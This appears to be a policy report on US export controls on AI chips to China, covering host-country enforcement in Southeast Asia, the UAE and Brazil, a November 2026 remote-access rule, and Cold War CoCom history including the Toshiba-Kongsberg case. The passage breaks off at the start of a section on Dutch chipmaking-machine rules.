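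The chips that Chinese developers train on are better evidence than either side's claims. Of 22 notable models that developers in China had built by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which finds signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips, which the developers could only have rented or smuggled. Developers may be starting to switch to Chinese chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a very large model on 50,000 of them, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unverified.

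### How far behind Chinese models are

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead rate China as equal to the G7 countries and their partners in models but well behind in chips and cloud computing. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, puts the top American models slightly ahead but finds that the gap narrowed sharply in 2025.

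The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 the leading American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in a ranking based on which answers users prefer. But a joint US and British assessment found that Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, was well below the latest American ones in cyber capabilities. The cyber result is more relevant to export controls with a military purpose.

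The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold lead in computing power would by itself put China about 13 months behind. That is a little over three months for each doubling. The institute also estimates that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, cuts the gap roughly in half, to about six and a half months. China has rejected American accusations that its companies do this aggressively.

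That estimate implies that chip controls would hold China back more if American companies could also prevent distillation. But the estimate depends on an assumed link between computing power and test scores, and Chinese developers are good at getting by with fewer chips. National chip totals are a rough guide in any case, because most AI chips probably serve customers or run other companies' software rather than train the leading models. A shortage may limit how many people a company can serve more than it lowers test scores.

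The chip shortage also forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions, a trade-off described in RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). An engineer who spends months adapting software to Huawei's chips is not improving the model, but the work will be useful if Washington later cuts off Nvidia chips.

The evidence suggests that the controls have reduced the number of chips China has, raised their price and delayed Chinese models by some months. Nobody has shown how much of the delay is due to the controls, because nobody can observe how quickly Chinese developers would have advanced with the same budgets and unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

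### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that export controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers they could never have won from Nvidia. The chipmakers can use the revenue to pay for research, and they learn to make fewer faulty chips as they produce more. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that TrendForce had forecast about half eight months earlier, and that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year.

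Investors seem to think the controls help Chinese chipmakers and hurt the companies that need chips. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the remote-access rule, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent, The Business Times reported.

Chinese chipmakers can have a high share of their home market and still supply few chips. If Nvidia sold nothing in China, Huawei and its local rivals would have the whole market even if they made only a thousand chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. So for the next few years, China loses much more from a ban on such chips than it gains in domestic production.

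Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. It set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chips before the 2022 controls. The Institute for Progress argues that China would create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States sold, and Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s that Washington approved supports this claim. The institute adds that Huawei cannot meet existing demand because allied controls limit its access to chipmaking machines.

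Beijing's earlier plans show that it wanted to replace American technology before the controls, but the controls may still have made a difference. Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could buy them freely. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong, speaking of China's drive to replace American technology after the November rule, told Bloomberg, "The timeline has accelerated but hasn't changed."

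How much the acceleration matters depends on whether China can obtain the memory and chipmaking machines it lacks. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine, largely because Huawei's manufacturer cannot buy the most advanced machines.

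## Will countries that trade in chips and host data centres enforce the controls?

Most governments that trade in chips or host data centres will probably act against smugglers once Washington threatens their supply of chips. They have been much slower to ask who rents the computing power in their data centres, because Chinese tenants bring them more money than smugglers do. None of the five countries that the United States placed under new licensing rules in November 2026 has refused to cooperate, but their promises are only weeks old. Washington had enforced its rules unevenly, which gave these governments little reason to do better.

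### Profit, politics and the protection of allies

Sanctions busting is trade or aid from a third country that makes up for what sanctions cut off, even if it is legal in that country. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early describes two motives for it, politics and profit. Some governments give the target aid or cheap credit, often at a loss, because they want its regime to survive, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Others seek profit, usually by letting their merchants trade with the target. Sanctions drive competitors out of the target's market, so the remaining sellers can charge more. Early's main example is Dubai, whose traders sold Iran goods it could no longer buy directly from the United States.

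Early also found that countries with a defence alliance with the United States were more likely than others to bust its sanctions for profit. An ally can expect Washington to forgive a good deal, since punishing it would put military cooperation at risk. Allies also tend to be rich trading nations, and a statistical model may not fully separate the effect of wealth and trade from that of the alliance. Still, the finding is worrying for chip controls, because Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, Singapore regularly hosts American warships, and Washington calls the United Arab Emirates a Major Defense Partner.

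Chips differ from most of the goods in Early's cases because Washington can withhold them from the third country too. A Dubai merchant who lost his American supplier could often buy something similar from Europe or Asia. A Malaysian data centre currently has no such alternative, since Huawei's output for 2026, measured in computing power, is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Washington can therefore punish a host country without disrupting its military ties.

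### What a host country stands to gain or lose

A government that profits from leaks should enforce the controls if:

p × L > R + D

Here L is what the country would lose if Washington cut off its chips or imposed other penalties, and p is how much more likely those penalties become if the government tolerates leaks. If it enforces the controls, R is the income it gives up and D is the harm it suffers from China's displeasure.

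Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $20 billion. Smuggling earns the country only $100 million a year, because most of the profit goes to a few traders, and China would respond to a crackdown by doing $100 million of damage. The government should act if tolerating smugglers raises the risk of a cut-off by more than 1 percentage point (0.2 ÷ 20). But if Chinese data-centre tenants bring in $3 billion a year, and China would do $500 million of damage if they were turned away, the government should turn them away only if keeping them raises the risk by more than 17.5 points (3.5 ÷ 20). A government that makes this calculation will therefore stop smuggling at a much lower risk of a cut-off than it would need to stop renting to Chinese tenants.

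The model treats a country as one decision-maker, which makes the country look more likely to comply than it is. A freight agent who is paid to move servers bears almost none of the national loss, and neither does a landlord who doesn't ask what his tenant is doing.

The income at stake is large. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Yet Malaysia's economy could bear some disruption. In the worst case modelled by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, data centres are interrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. Economic growth in 2027 would then be 0.19 percentage points lower.

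The consequences of displeasing China are harder to estimate. Beijing complained in late 2025 about a trade agreement in which Malaysia had promised to cooperate with American export controls. After the November 2026 rule, it directed its public threats at Washington rather than at the host countries. The host countries still have reason to be careful, since China is one of the largest trading partners of every country discussed here.

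### Malaysia

In July 2025 Malaysia introduced permits for high-performance AI chips of American origin. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* described the permits as covering chips that enter or leave the country, but later accounts limit them to export, transit and transshipment, and Malaysia still requires no licence to import the chips. The government acted within weeks of an American letter that threatened a 25 per cent tariff and warned about rerouted goods. An analyst at TA Securities thought the government was trying to keep Malaysia from becoming a target of chip controls.

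Permits work only if exporters declare what they are shipping, and many may not have. For 2024 and 2025, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysian customs recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If traders mislabelled the servers, or moved them through a free port without declaring an export, no official would have asked for a permit. About three-quarters of that period came before the permit rule, so the gap is evidence of weak customs control in general but little evidence of whether the permits worked.

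The government knew even less about chips that stayed in the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Operators did not have to tell anyone who their end users were. On 12 November 2026, four days before the American rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would be legally required to disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes) they import. He later limited the requirement to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and admitted that his ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers.

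Collecting those details could take a while because many operators have signed confidentiality agreements. Some also provide only the building, power and cooling for machines that belong to a tenant, who may rent them to somebody else. A broader data-centre bill is due to reach parliament in 2027.

Malaysia's handling of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, suggests that officials act more in response to pressure than on their own initiative. Johari said on 10 November that they were not investigating its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, because they had no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. Three days later, after the scandal over Megaspeed had brought down Nvidia's chief executive, the ministry said that it had not cleared the company and was checking customs records. Johari has a fair point about evidence, though. He told Malaysiakini (*Malaysia seeks US clarification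 on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*) that he had yet to see documents showing that data-centre tenants had sold their chips on, and that Washington should tell Malaysia which firms were bringing them in.

### Singapore

In February 2025, a minister, Tan See Leng, told Singapore's parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other states' unilateral controls, but would act against companies that used deception to evade them, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. He said Singapore accounted for about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, while less than 1 per cent of that revenue came from goods delivered there, because global companies often pay their bills through Singapore and send the machines elsewhere. Customs officers at its port therefore have few chips to inspect, and most of the useful evidence is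 in contracts and invoices.

Later that month Singapore charged three men with fraud. Prosecutors allege that they lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in transactions worth about $390 million. The servers went to Malaysia, and the authorities did not know whether that was their final destination. Singapore brought the case under its own law, so the alleged crime is deceiving a supplier rather than breaking an American rule. That law would be little use if a buyer told the supplier the truth and the supplier sold to him anyway.

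The Megaspeed inquiry also began in February 2025. Singapore suspected false declarations about servers, and learned only around June that BIS wanted to check what had happened to the company's shipments. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said investigators had received very little information from Supermicro, the American company they believe was involved in the transactions. The home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help, though Teo acknowledged that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding evidence.

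Twenty-one months later the inquiry was still open, and Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former top executive, was believed to be in China. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had received no formal request about the matter from Singapore or the United States. Megaspeed's chips had supposedly gone to data centres in several countries, so an investigator in any one of them could trace only some of the chips. If the governments had shared their records, they could have found the apparent shortfall sooner than Epoch AI did.

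Singapore has the best record of the Southeast Asian countries because it opened both cases before the United States required licences for chip exports to it. It has been slow to finish them, partly because it has lacked American help.

### Thailand

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro over the sale of servers worth about $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that many of the servers went on to China, and that the conspirators set out non-working replicas for inspectors to count. The indictment does not name the company, but press reports have identified it as OBON, a Thai AI firm. Even if prosecutors prove this, the Thai government may not have known about it. The case suggests that counting servers is a weak check if inspectors don't switch them on.

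Thailand also seems to have hosted large-scale legal access. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers there. He attributed the claim to the White House. If Moonshot rented the servers from a company that was not Chinese-owned, the rental needed no licence under BIS's advice at the time.

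The Thai government paid little attention to either problem before the November rule. The Taiwanese news report *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口* (聯合新聞網) says that Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul had thought American controls were unlikely to affect Thailand. In early November, his cabinet approved a new framework that sorts data centres into seven classes by electricity use.

Complying may cost Thailand less than Malaysia because its data-centre industry is younger. A vice-chairman of the Thai data-centre association said in 聯合新聞網's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局* that the government had only just begun to allocate power to new sites. If it had done so six months earlier, operators would already have signed contracts with Chinese customers. They can still look for other tenants.

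### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates have faced this kind of pressure before. In February 2007 BIS proposed a new list of countries where diversion was a particular concern, and the Emirates were the obvious candidate. They adopted an export-control law that August, and BIS never completed the list. Goods continued to reach Iran through Dubai for years, which suggests that a threat can produce a law quickly without ensuring that customs officers apply it.

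The chip trade gave Washington more leverage. In 2023 and 2024 the Emirati AI company G42, which needed American processors, removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42.

In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a group of countries that receive favourable treatment under its rules. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that BIS cited the country's commitment to export controls, its commercial ties and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Emirates' sales of battlefield goods to Russia evidently did not disqualify them, which is roughly what one would expect from Early's finding about allies.

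According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the easier access to AI chips extends only to entities that BIS has approved. This may be easier to enforce than a country-wide rule, because an approved company would not want to lose its approval, and BIS can withdraw that approval without a dispute between governments.

### American enforcement

The chance of punishment depends on whether anyone in Washington notices a leak, and BIS is small for that job. Its 2025 budget was about $191 million, less than the $252 million penalty it later agreed with Applied Materials. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth about thirteen times that budget. CNAS noted in 2025 that one BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia.

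Washington also left its own rules unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a new section on worldwide licensing, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too, at least for Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS clarified this only on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It explained that the requirement had applied throughout, but that legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

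Most other buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia needed no licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required one from May 2025, and its replacement came 18 months later. The administration had objected that a worldwide scheme would burden American companies and friendly governments. That was a serious objection, but the administration could have required licences for a few risky destinations in the meantime, as it eventually did.

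In practice, Nvidia did much of the checking, even though it had an interest in selling chips. It required its cloud partners in Malaysia to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. Such a limit still allows a Chinese company to rent a very large number of chips from a large enough partner.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He had said for years that there was no evidence of this. Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies, and Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly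 diverted anything. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though its general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after attempts to inspect some shipments failed.

Lawmakers who questioned Teter in private said he had contradicted Huang. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company making chips for video games.

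Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and is developing software to detect diverted chips. These steps are probably worthwhile, but they also show how few safeguards Nvidia had while it was selling Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS's new rule, in force since 19 November, changes both the requirements for host countries and the likely penalty for ignoring them. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS reviews each application individually, considering how well the country controls its exports and cooperates with American investigators. American-owned buyers need no licence if the exporter files monthly reports. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Emirates have a separate arrangement,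 with an exception for approved entities and a presumption that BIS will approve other applications. A Singaporean company therefore faces a stricter review than an Emirati one.

The other part concerns remote access, and it applies to data centres anywhere abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives customers from China, or from other states under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That includes customers whose ultimate parent company is in one of those states. With a TPP of about 15,800 for each H100:

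12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The usual figure of 750 H100s comes from rounding the chip's total processing performance (TPP) up to 16,000. About 330 B200s would also reach the limit. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 700,000 H100-equivalents that data centres with probable Chinese tenants added in Malaysia and Indonesia between January and October, so the limit covers almost any rental large enough to train a leading model.

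Several provisions close obvious ways round it:

- **Linked sites:** An operator must add together the capacity of data centres that share work, so splitting a cluster between buildings does not help.
- **Indirect customers:** The limit also covers computing power that a non-Chinese company uses to train a model for a Chinese one.
- **Customer checks:** Before shipping, an exporter must get evidence of how the data centre screens its customers, including for indirect Chinese ownership or control.
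- **Later changes:** A data centre that starts serving large Chinese customers after delivery needs permission then.

Law firms describe differently what happens if a data centre won't provide the information. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that BIS will presume the exporter knew of the forbidden use. A&O Shearman calls a refusal a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. A careful seller would stop in either case. The main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

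Operators that already supplied a "significant volume" of computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The rule does not define "significant volume". An operator that ignores the deadline faces restrictions on future shipments, but its installed chips will continue to work. The threat is therefore strongest against companies that plan to add or replace chips.

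BIS also claimed that its older rules had always covered chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf, and data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. Nvidia's 49 per cent limit is just below that threshold. BIS's claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that renting out computing power fell outside the rules, but it told companies that had understood them differently to report themselves. Fedasiuk says that the Commerce Department's lawyers decided in the mid-2000s that the department had no authority to license remote computing at all, so a company with enough at stake could challenge BIS's interpretation in court.

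The threat of penalties matters most to governments. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and possible penalties include restrictions on their exports to the United States, controls on other kinds of chip and a lower status in the American licensing system, as Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) reports. Washington has therefore raised both L and p in the comparison above. It has also given host governments an excuse, because they can tell Beijing that the Americans left them no choice.

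### How the five governments replied

Malaysia gave the clearest answer. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg on 25 November, "We will comply". The government has promised to tell data centres not to host or serve the companies in the region that Washington had just blacklisted. It will also pass on the American requirements to all 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially receives them. Johari put the duty on the operators, who can comply if they want the chips. None of this commits Malaysian inspectors to look for Chinese tenants.

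Singapore asked for "trusted access", meaning a dependable supply for companies that pass the checks. Teo spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and the two governments agreed to work out practical arrangements, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. Singapore's complaint is mostly that the rules are unfair, because the local telecoms company Singtel needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same building can import without one.

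Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to examine data centres that import advanced chips and to act against any that re-export them. She warned that new projects might be unable to finish construction without American approval. Her promise concerns smuggling, but she said less about companies that rent capacity in the data centres.

Indonesia was more defensive at first. In The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026), its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the country used its chips in line with international law and called it both nonaligned and a friend of the United States. *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reports that by 27 November she was asking data centres to find out who their customers were and what they were computing. On paper, this goes further than Malaysia's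 disclosure duty, but it is only a request. It is also unclear how hard the police have worked on the FBI's request to investigate Megaspeed. The Straits Times reported that they had searched the company's Jakarta office and found server racks without GPUs. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) reported that the police confirmed the FBI's request but denied carrying out any search.

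Washington listed Brazil because of its rapid data-centre growth and Huawei's cloud business there, but did not accuse it of deliberately diverting chips, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Brazil responded by setting up a task force under two ministers, and stressed that the rule required authorisation and was not a ban. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that officials considered contesting the rule but were not very worried, and that they recognised how much control the United States has over the supply. ByteDance is the client for a large data-centre complex under construction in the state of Ceará, so Brazil may soon have to choose between keeping a Chinese tenant and getting American chips.

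All five replies are consistent with the view that if these countries break sanctions, they do it for profit, and that they will bargain over what they get in return for stopping. None of the replies defended China's right to the chips. But governments have a strong reason to sound cooperative while their licence applications are pending, so customer lists, prosecutions and cancelled Chinese contracts will be better evidence.

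Washington could still weaken its own case. In late November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers to stop deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply (cited in The Thaiger, *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*). Singapore's government said such reports were unconfirmed. Operators also lacked clear guidance on how to apply for a licence, although the 90 days had already begun. On 20 November, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (The Jakarta Post, *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad*, 2026), and he made no exception for countries that cooperate.

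A host country gains from enforcing the controls only if it is treated better than one that does not. If Malaysia turns away its Chinese tenants and still waits a year for chips, it will have lost their business and received little in return. Its neighbours, and traders deciding whether to declare their next shipment, will then have less reason to comply.

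## Will allies that make chips and chipmaking machines enforce the controls?

Allied governments will probably keep enforcing controls on the most advanced chips and machines, but they are less dependable on older machines, spare parts and repairs. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own machine controls in 2023 under American pressure, and China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose to a record the following year. The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc also had gaps throughout, though its members had more reason to fear their target, and less trade to lose, than today's allies do.

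### CoCom and its exceptions

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany joined that year and Japan in 1953. According to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, CoCom included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland when Australia joined in April 1989. CoCom closed in March 1994.

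CoCom had no treaty. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), says the members probably never put their agreement in writing. They had no legal duty to attend meetings or obey decisions. Their secrecy protected governments from opponents at home. West German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if members tried to make it a formal organisation.

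The members kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial goods, which included computers, jet engines and other civilian products with military uses. The embargo list reached 285 items during the Korean War and shrank to 118 by July 1958, as tensions eased and European governments pressed for more trade.

A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked the others for an exception, and a single objection could block it. In 1977 the committee considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of those cases, which European officials thought hypocritical because it had submitted 419 of the requests itself. It probably submitted so many because American firms led the world in computers, which made up 63 per cent of the value of approved exceptions that year.

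CoCom's 3 per cent rejection rate is weak evidence of how strict it was, because governments often kept awkward sales away from the committee or settled them privately. The CIA considered this perhaps CoCom's greatest weakness. Exporters had to report their own sales to their governments, which then had to bring the applications to Paris.

A 1976 case shows how this could punish an honest applicant. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then relented because the Soviets could get similar presses from France. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) reports that the French had exported theirs without asking CoCom. France never admitted it, so CoCom refused the American request.

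### American pressure on CoCom's members

In the early years the United States could threaten to withdraw aid. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 required the president to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states, unless the president found that ending it would harm American security. No president ended aid under the act. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid, so the threat was much weaker.

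Washington could also refuse re-export licences. A French company needed permission from the US Commerce Department to resell an American product to the Soviet Union. No other member claimed this power, and America's allies suspected it of delaying licences to help American firms. They also found American policy hard to predict. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French company eventually won the contract.

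American pressure worked best on West Germany, which relied most on the United States. In November 1962 Washington tried to stop its allies from selling wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It proposed the embargo in NATO because it knew Britain would not agree to one in CoCom. West German companies had to cancel contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling similar pipe. The Soviets finished the pipeline about a year late and expanded their own pipe industry.

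President Ronald Reagan went further in 1982, when he forbade European companies to supply equipment based on American technology for a Siberian gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban after five months. The United States now claims similar authority over foreign-made goods under the foreign direct product rule, but allied chipmakers would find it much harder to do without American tools than the pipeline suppliers did.

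Neutral countries stayed outside CoCom, but Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the goods on its lists, cooperated informally. OTA called this cooperation somewhat unpredictable, though neither country wanted a serious confrontation over a sale. Wrubel describes Sweden, Switzerland and Austria as important routes for diversion. From 1985, American law offered easier licensing to countries outside CoCom that adopted comparable controls, which gave neutral governments a commercial reason to cooperate.

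### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker half owned by Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for cutting ships' propellers. A more precisely cut propeller makes less noise, which makes a submarine harder to find. Each machine controlled nine axes of movement at once, whereas CoCom's limit was two. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided them. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the machines cost $17.4 million, and Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis models for another $10.7 million in 1983.

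Both companies obtained export licences by lying. Toshiba Machine's application described a two-axis machine for an electricity utility in Leningrad, and no Japanese official noticed that the company had shipped something else. The machines went to a shipyard in the city. According to The Christian Science Monitor, lawyers Toshiba later hired to investigate concluded that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorised the sales.

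Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the small Japanese trading company that had arranged it tried to blackmail those involved, then wrote to CoCom. In another, American defence officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and worked out what had happened.

Japan was slow to act on the evidence. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's journal, the United States first raised the matter with Japan in 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. American officials returned in December with fuller intelligence, but Japan rejected it using information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987. Japan began one only that spring, after the American press had reported the story, and then admitted the breach.

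The companies faced penalties in their own countries and in the United States.

| Company | Penalties at home | US sanctions from 28 December 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | Fine of 2 million yen (about $15,700); one-year ban on exports to communist countries; suspended prison sentences for two executives | Three-year ban on imports and government contracts |
| Toshiba Corporation | No legal penalty, but its chairman and president resigned | Three-year ban on government contracts |
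| Kongsberg's trading company | Closed by the government; manager charged | Three-year ban on imports and government contracts |
| Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | Reorganisation and a ban on business with the Soviet bloc | Three-year ban on government contracts |
| C. Itoh, the export broker | Three-month ban on machine-tool exports to the Soviet bloc | None |

The fine was less than a thousandth of the price of the nine-axis machines. The time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had passed, so the court could convict only over parts and software that Toshiba Machine supplied later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The export ban hurt the company much more, at an estimated cost of over $100 million.

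The US Senate had voted to ban all imports from Toshiba Corporation for two to five years. The company sold about $2.3 billion of goods a year in the United States, and American manufacturers that bought its components lobbied against the ban. Japanese officials argued that stopping such exports was their job and that American sanctions would hinder that work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The final measures, set out in *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988), limited the import ban to the two subsidiaries.

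The scandal did improve enforcement in Japan and Norway, which had lacked the staff to keep their CoCom promises. Japan lengthened the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its CoCom inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office alone. It planned to hire more officials, randomly check companies' internal procedures and tell customs officers about planned exports.

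Nobody has established how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale. John Walker, an American naval officer spying for Moscow, had already revealed how easily the United States could track Soviet submarines. His information gave the Soviets a reason to buy the machines, but also a reason to find other ways to make submarines quieter.

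### What the embargo did to Soviet computing

The Soviet Union fell behind in computing while CoCom was in force, but it would probably have fallen behind anyway. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more for computer memory and over ten for high-performance magnetic storage. The agency compared the dates when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. It thought its estimates of the lead would be several years longer if it could also measure quality and quantity.

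The CIA gave nine main reasons for the lag, including rigid central planning, secrecy between institutes, quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and officials' fear that computers would weaken their control of information. The embargo was not among them, though it may have contributed to one, the Soviets' shortage of computer-aided design and manufacturing.

The Soviets also struggled to use foreign technology when they could get it. A Japanese company built them a complete factory for computer memory in Yerevan, Armenia, and handed it over in December 1976. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 per cent of capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

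Espionage and copying helped the Soviets follow the West but not catch up. Wrubel cites estimates that they illegally acquired 30,000 pieces of advanced equipment from the late 1970s, and that stolen technology helped as many as 5,000 military research projects. Soviet copies of American microprocessors typically appeared four to seven years after the originals. By then American companies had newer designs, and the Soviets were making perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-communist world.

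Evidence also suggests that the embargo made a difference. In November 1985 the Soviets wanted to buy a complete personal-computer plant from the West, and the CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) called CoCom's restrictions "a major obstacle". The agency had also warned that a complete Western factory, or detailed production instructions, could temporarily close a particular gap. The embargo therefore probably lengthened a lag that Soviet planning had created, though no one knows by how many years.

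China uses foreign machines very well, so the Soviet experience is a poor guide to it. Chinese factories have skilled engineers, demanding customers and good suppliers of many materials. A shipment of banned equipment is therefore likely to help China more than it would have helped the Soviet Union, and a missing machine is more likely to be what limits production.

### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines

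CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is of little use against China. Changes to its control lists need every member's agreement, so Russia, which is a member, can block them. Members also can't veto each other's sales. The United States has therefore made separate deals with the few governments whose companies matter most.

The Netherlands has the greatest influence because ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print chip patterns. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government declined to renew the licence for the first sale of one to China, and ASML has never delivered one there. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict some older kinds of machine, but the three governments did not publish the terms.

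The resulting Dutch rules came in stages:

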